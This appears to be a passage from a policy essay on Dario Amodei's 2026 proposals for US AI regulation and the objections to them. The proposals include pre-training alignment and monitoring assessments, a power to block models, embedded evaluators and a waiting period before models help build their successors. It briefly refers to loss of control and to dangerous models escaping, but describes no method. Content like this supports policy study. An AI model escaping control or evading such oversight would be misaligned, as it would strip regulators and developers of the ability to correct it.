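Amodei's position on regulation became more demanding during 2026. In June, he wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In September, he asked developers to admit outside evaluators and work together to limit the pace of progress before laws were in place. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes his warning that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. For example, competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

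On 30 November he proposed that Congress write the rules instead. His outline has five parts:

1. Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security before they began training a frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
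3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to improve future models.
5. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

The second part includes a power to block a model, which existing American law lacks. An outside authority with that power could stop a developer even if its leadership wanted to go ahead and its competitors were doing so. It could also act before training, when there is no dangerous model yet to escape or be stolen.

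The waiting period would slow the fastest developers most. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose each new model has to exist before work on its successor can begin. A company that normally takes six months per generation would take eight or nine months, slowing its pace by a quarter to a third. A company that had automated its research and needed only four weeks would take about 13 to 17 weeks, slowing its pace by roughly 70 to 75%. No developer could produce more than about six generations a year, however good its automation became.

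Developers would keep using the previous model while they waited, so progress would slow somewhat less. They might also split one large improvement into several small ones, none of which counted as significant. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day waiting period that exempts work on security, alignment and safety. The trial could show whether staff can keep exempt research separate from work that also makes models more capable. But the shortest waiting period proposed for Congress to require is 60 days, and a 14-day trial can't show how much that would slow progress.

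Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every regulation. Liability would encourage precautions that no regulator had thought of. It wouldn't be enough on its own, because the damage from a pandemic could far exceed any company's assets, and it might be impossible to trace the outbreak to a particular model.

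#### Objections that the proposals are too weak

Zvi supports most of these ideas but doubts they have enough force. The major developers already test their models and use outside testers, so a law that only required testing would change little. An unwilling company could write a risk report that met every formal requirement but revealed nothing useful. He also says developers have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

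These objections are mostly about details that Amodei's outline leaves open. A law would have to specify who appoints the testers, which results would block a model and how quickly a company could appeal. Without these details, a regulator with the power to block a model might never find sufficient grounds to do so.

Others reject slowing AI progress as a way to make it safe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Rep. Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Sen. Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He expects great benefits from AI, believes companies can build it safely, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible, but Zvi points out that he doesn't explain how the company would find out.

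### The case against binding controls

Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic controls for the opposite reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that if AI develops like earlier technologies, such controls will make its ordinary harms, including inequality, much worse. They prefer to make society more resilient and to reduce uncertainty before imposing rules. This is a strong argument against permanent restrictions on who may build AI. It is weaker against a 60-day wait for a few of the world's most capable models, because the wait is temporary and would give researchers time to reduce some of that uncertainty.

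Another worry is that powerful companies will come to control the rules. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* recalls the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Anthropic could pay for audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a new competitor. In the Freedom Bunker account, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the related objection that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

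Limiting the rules to the most capable models would protect most small companies, but not one about to catch up with the leaders. Requiring officials to publish their reasons, meet deadlines and defend decisions in court would make it harder for them to abuse their power, but would also slow the regulator down. For a danger that might grow within days, a law could allow an immediate but short suspension and require a full hearing before any extension.

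A speed limit may also be difficult to verify. The New Indian Express compares it to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering ordinary questions. This is a serious problem for an agreement with China, but it is more manageable within one country, where evaluators could check a company's records of which model had worked on what, if they actually had the same access as an employee.

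The hardest objection concerns foreign rivals. The same article describes a mathematical model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the other player speeds up to catch up. The article places Amodei's September essay in this situation because he wanted American developers to slow down and export controls to hold China back. In the model, though, the danger ends when the trailing player comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it runs short of chips.

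Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the waiting period added its full length to each generation, three generations would use up six to nine months of that lead. The lead could disappear within a few generations unless Chinese developers also slowed down, by agreement or for lack of chips. Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, end remote access from China to data centres and protect model weights from theft. Whether these measures would work well enough is probably the most important practical question about his plan, and it can't be answered with two-player theory. A government could reduce the risk by making the waiting period adjustable and reviewing the lead before each extension.

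Congress may take up some of these proposals in 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats take control of both chambers in January and their leaders have called for a bill. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto any bill they passed. Overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
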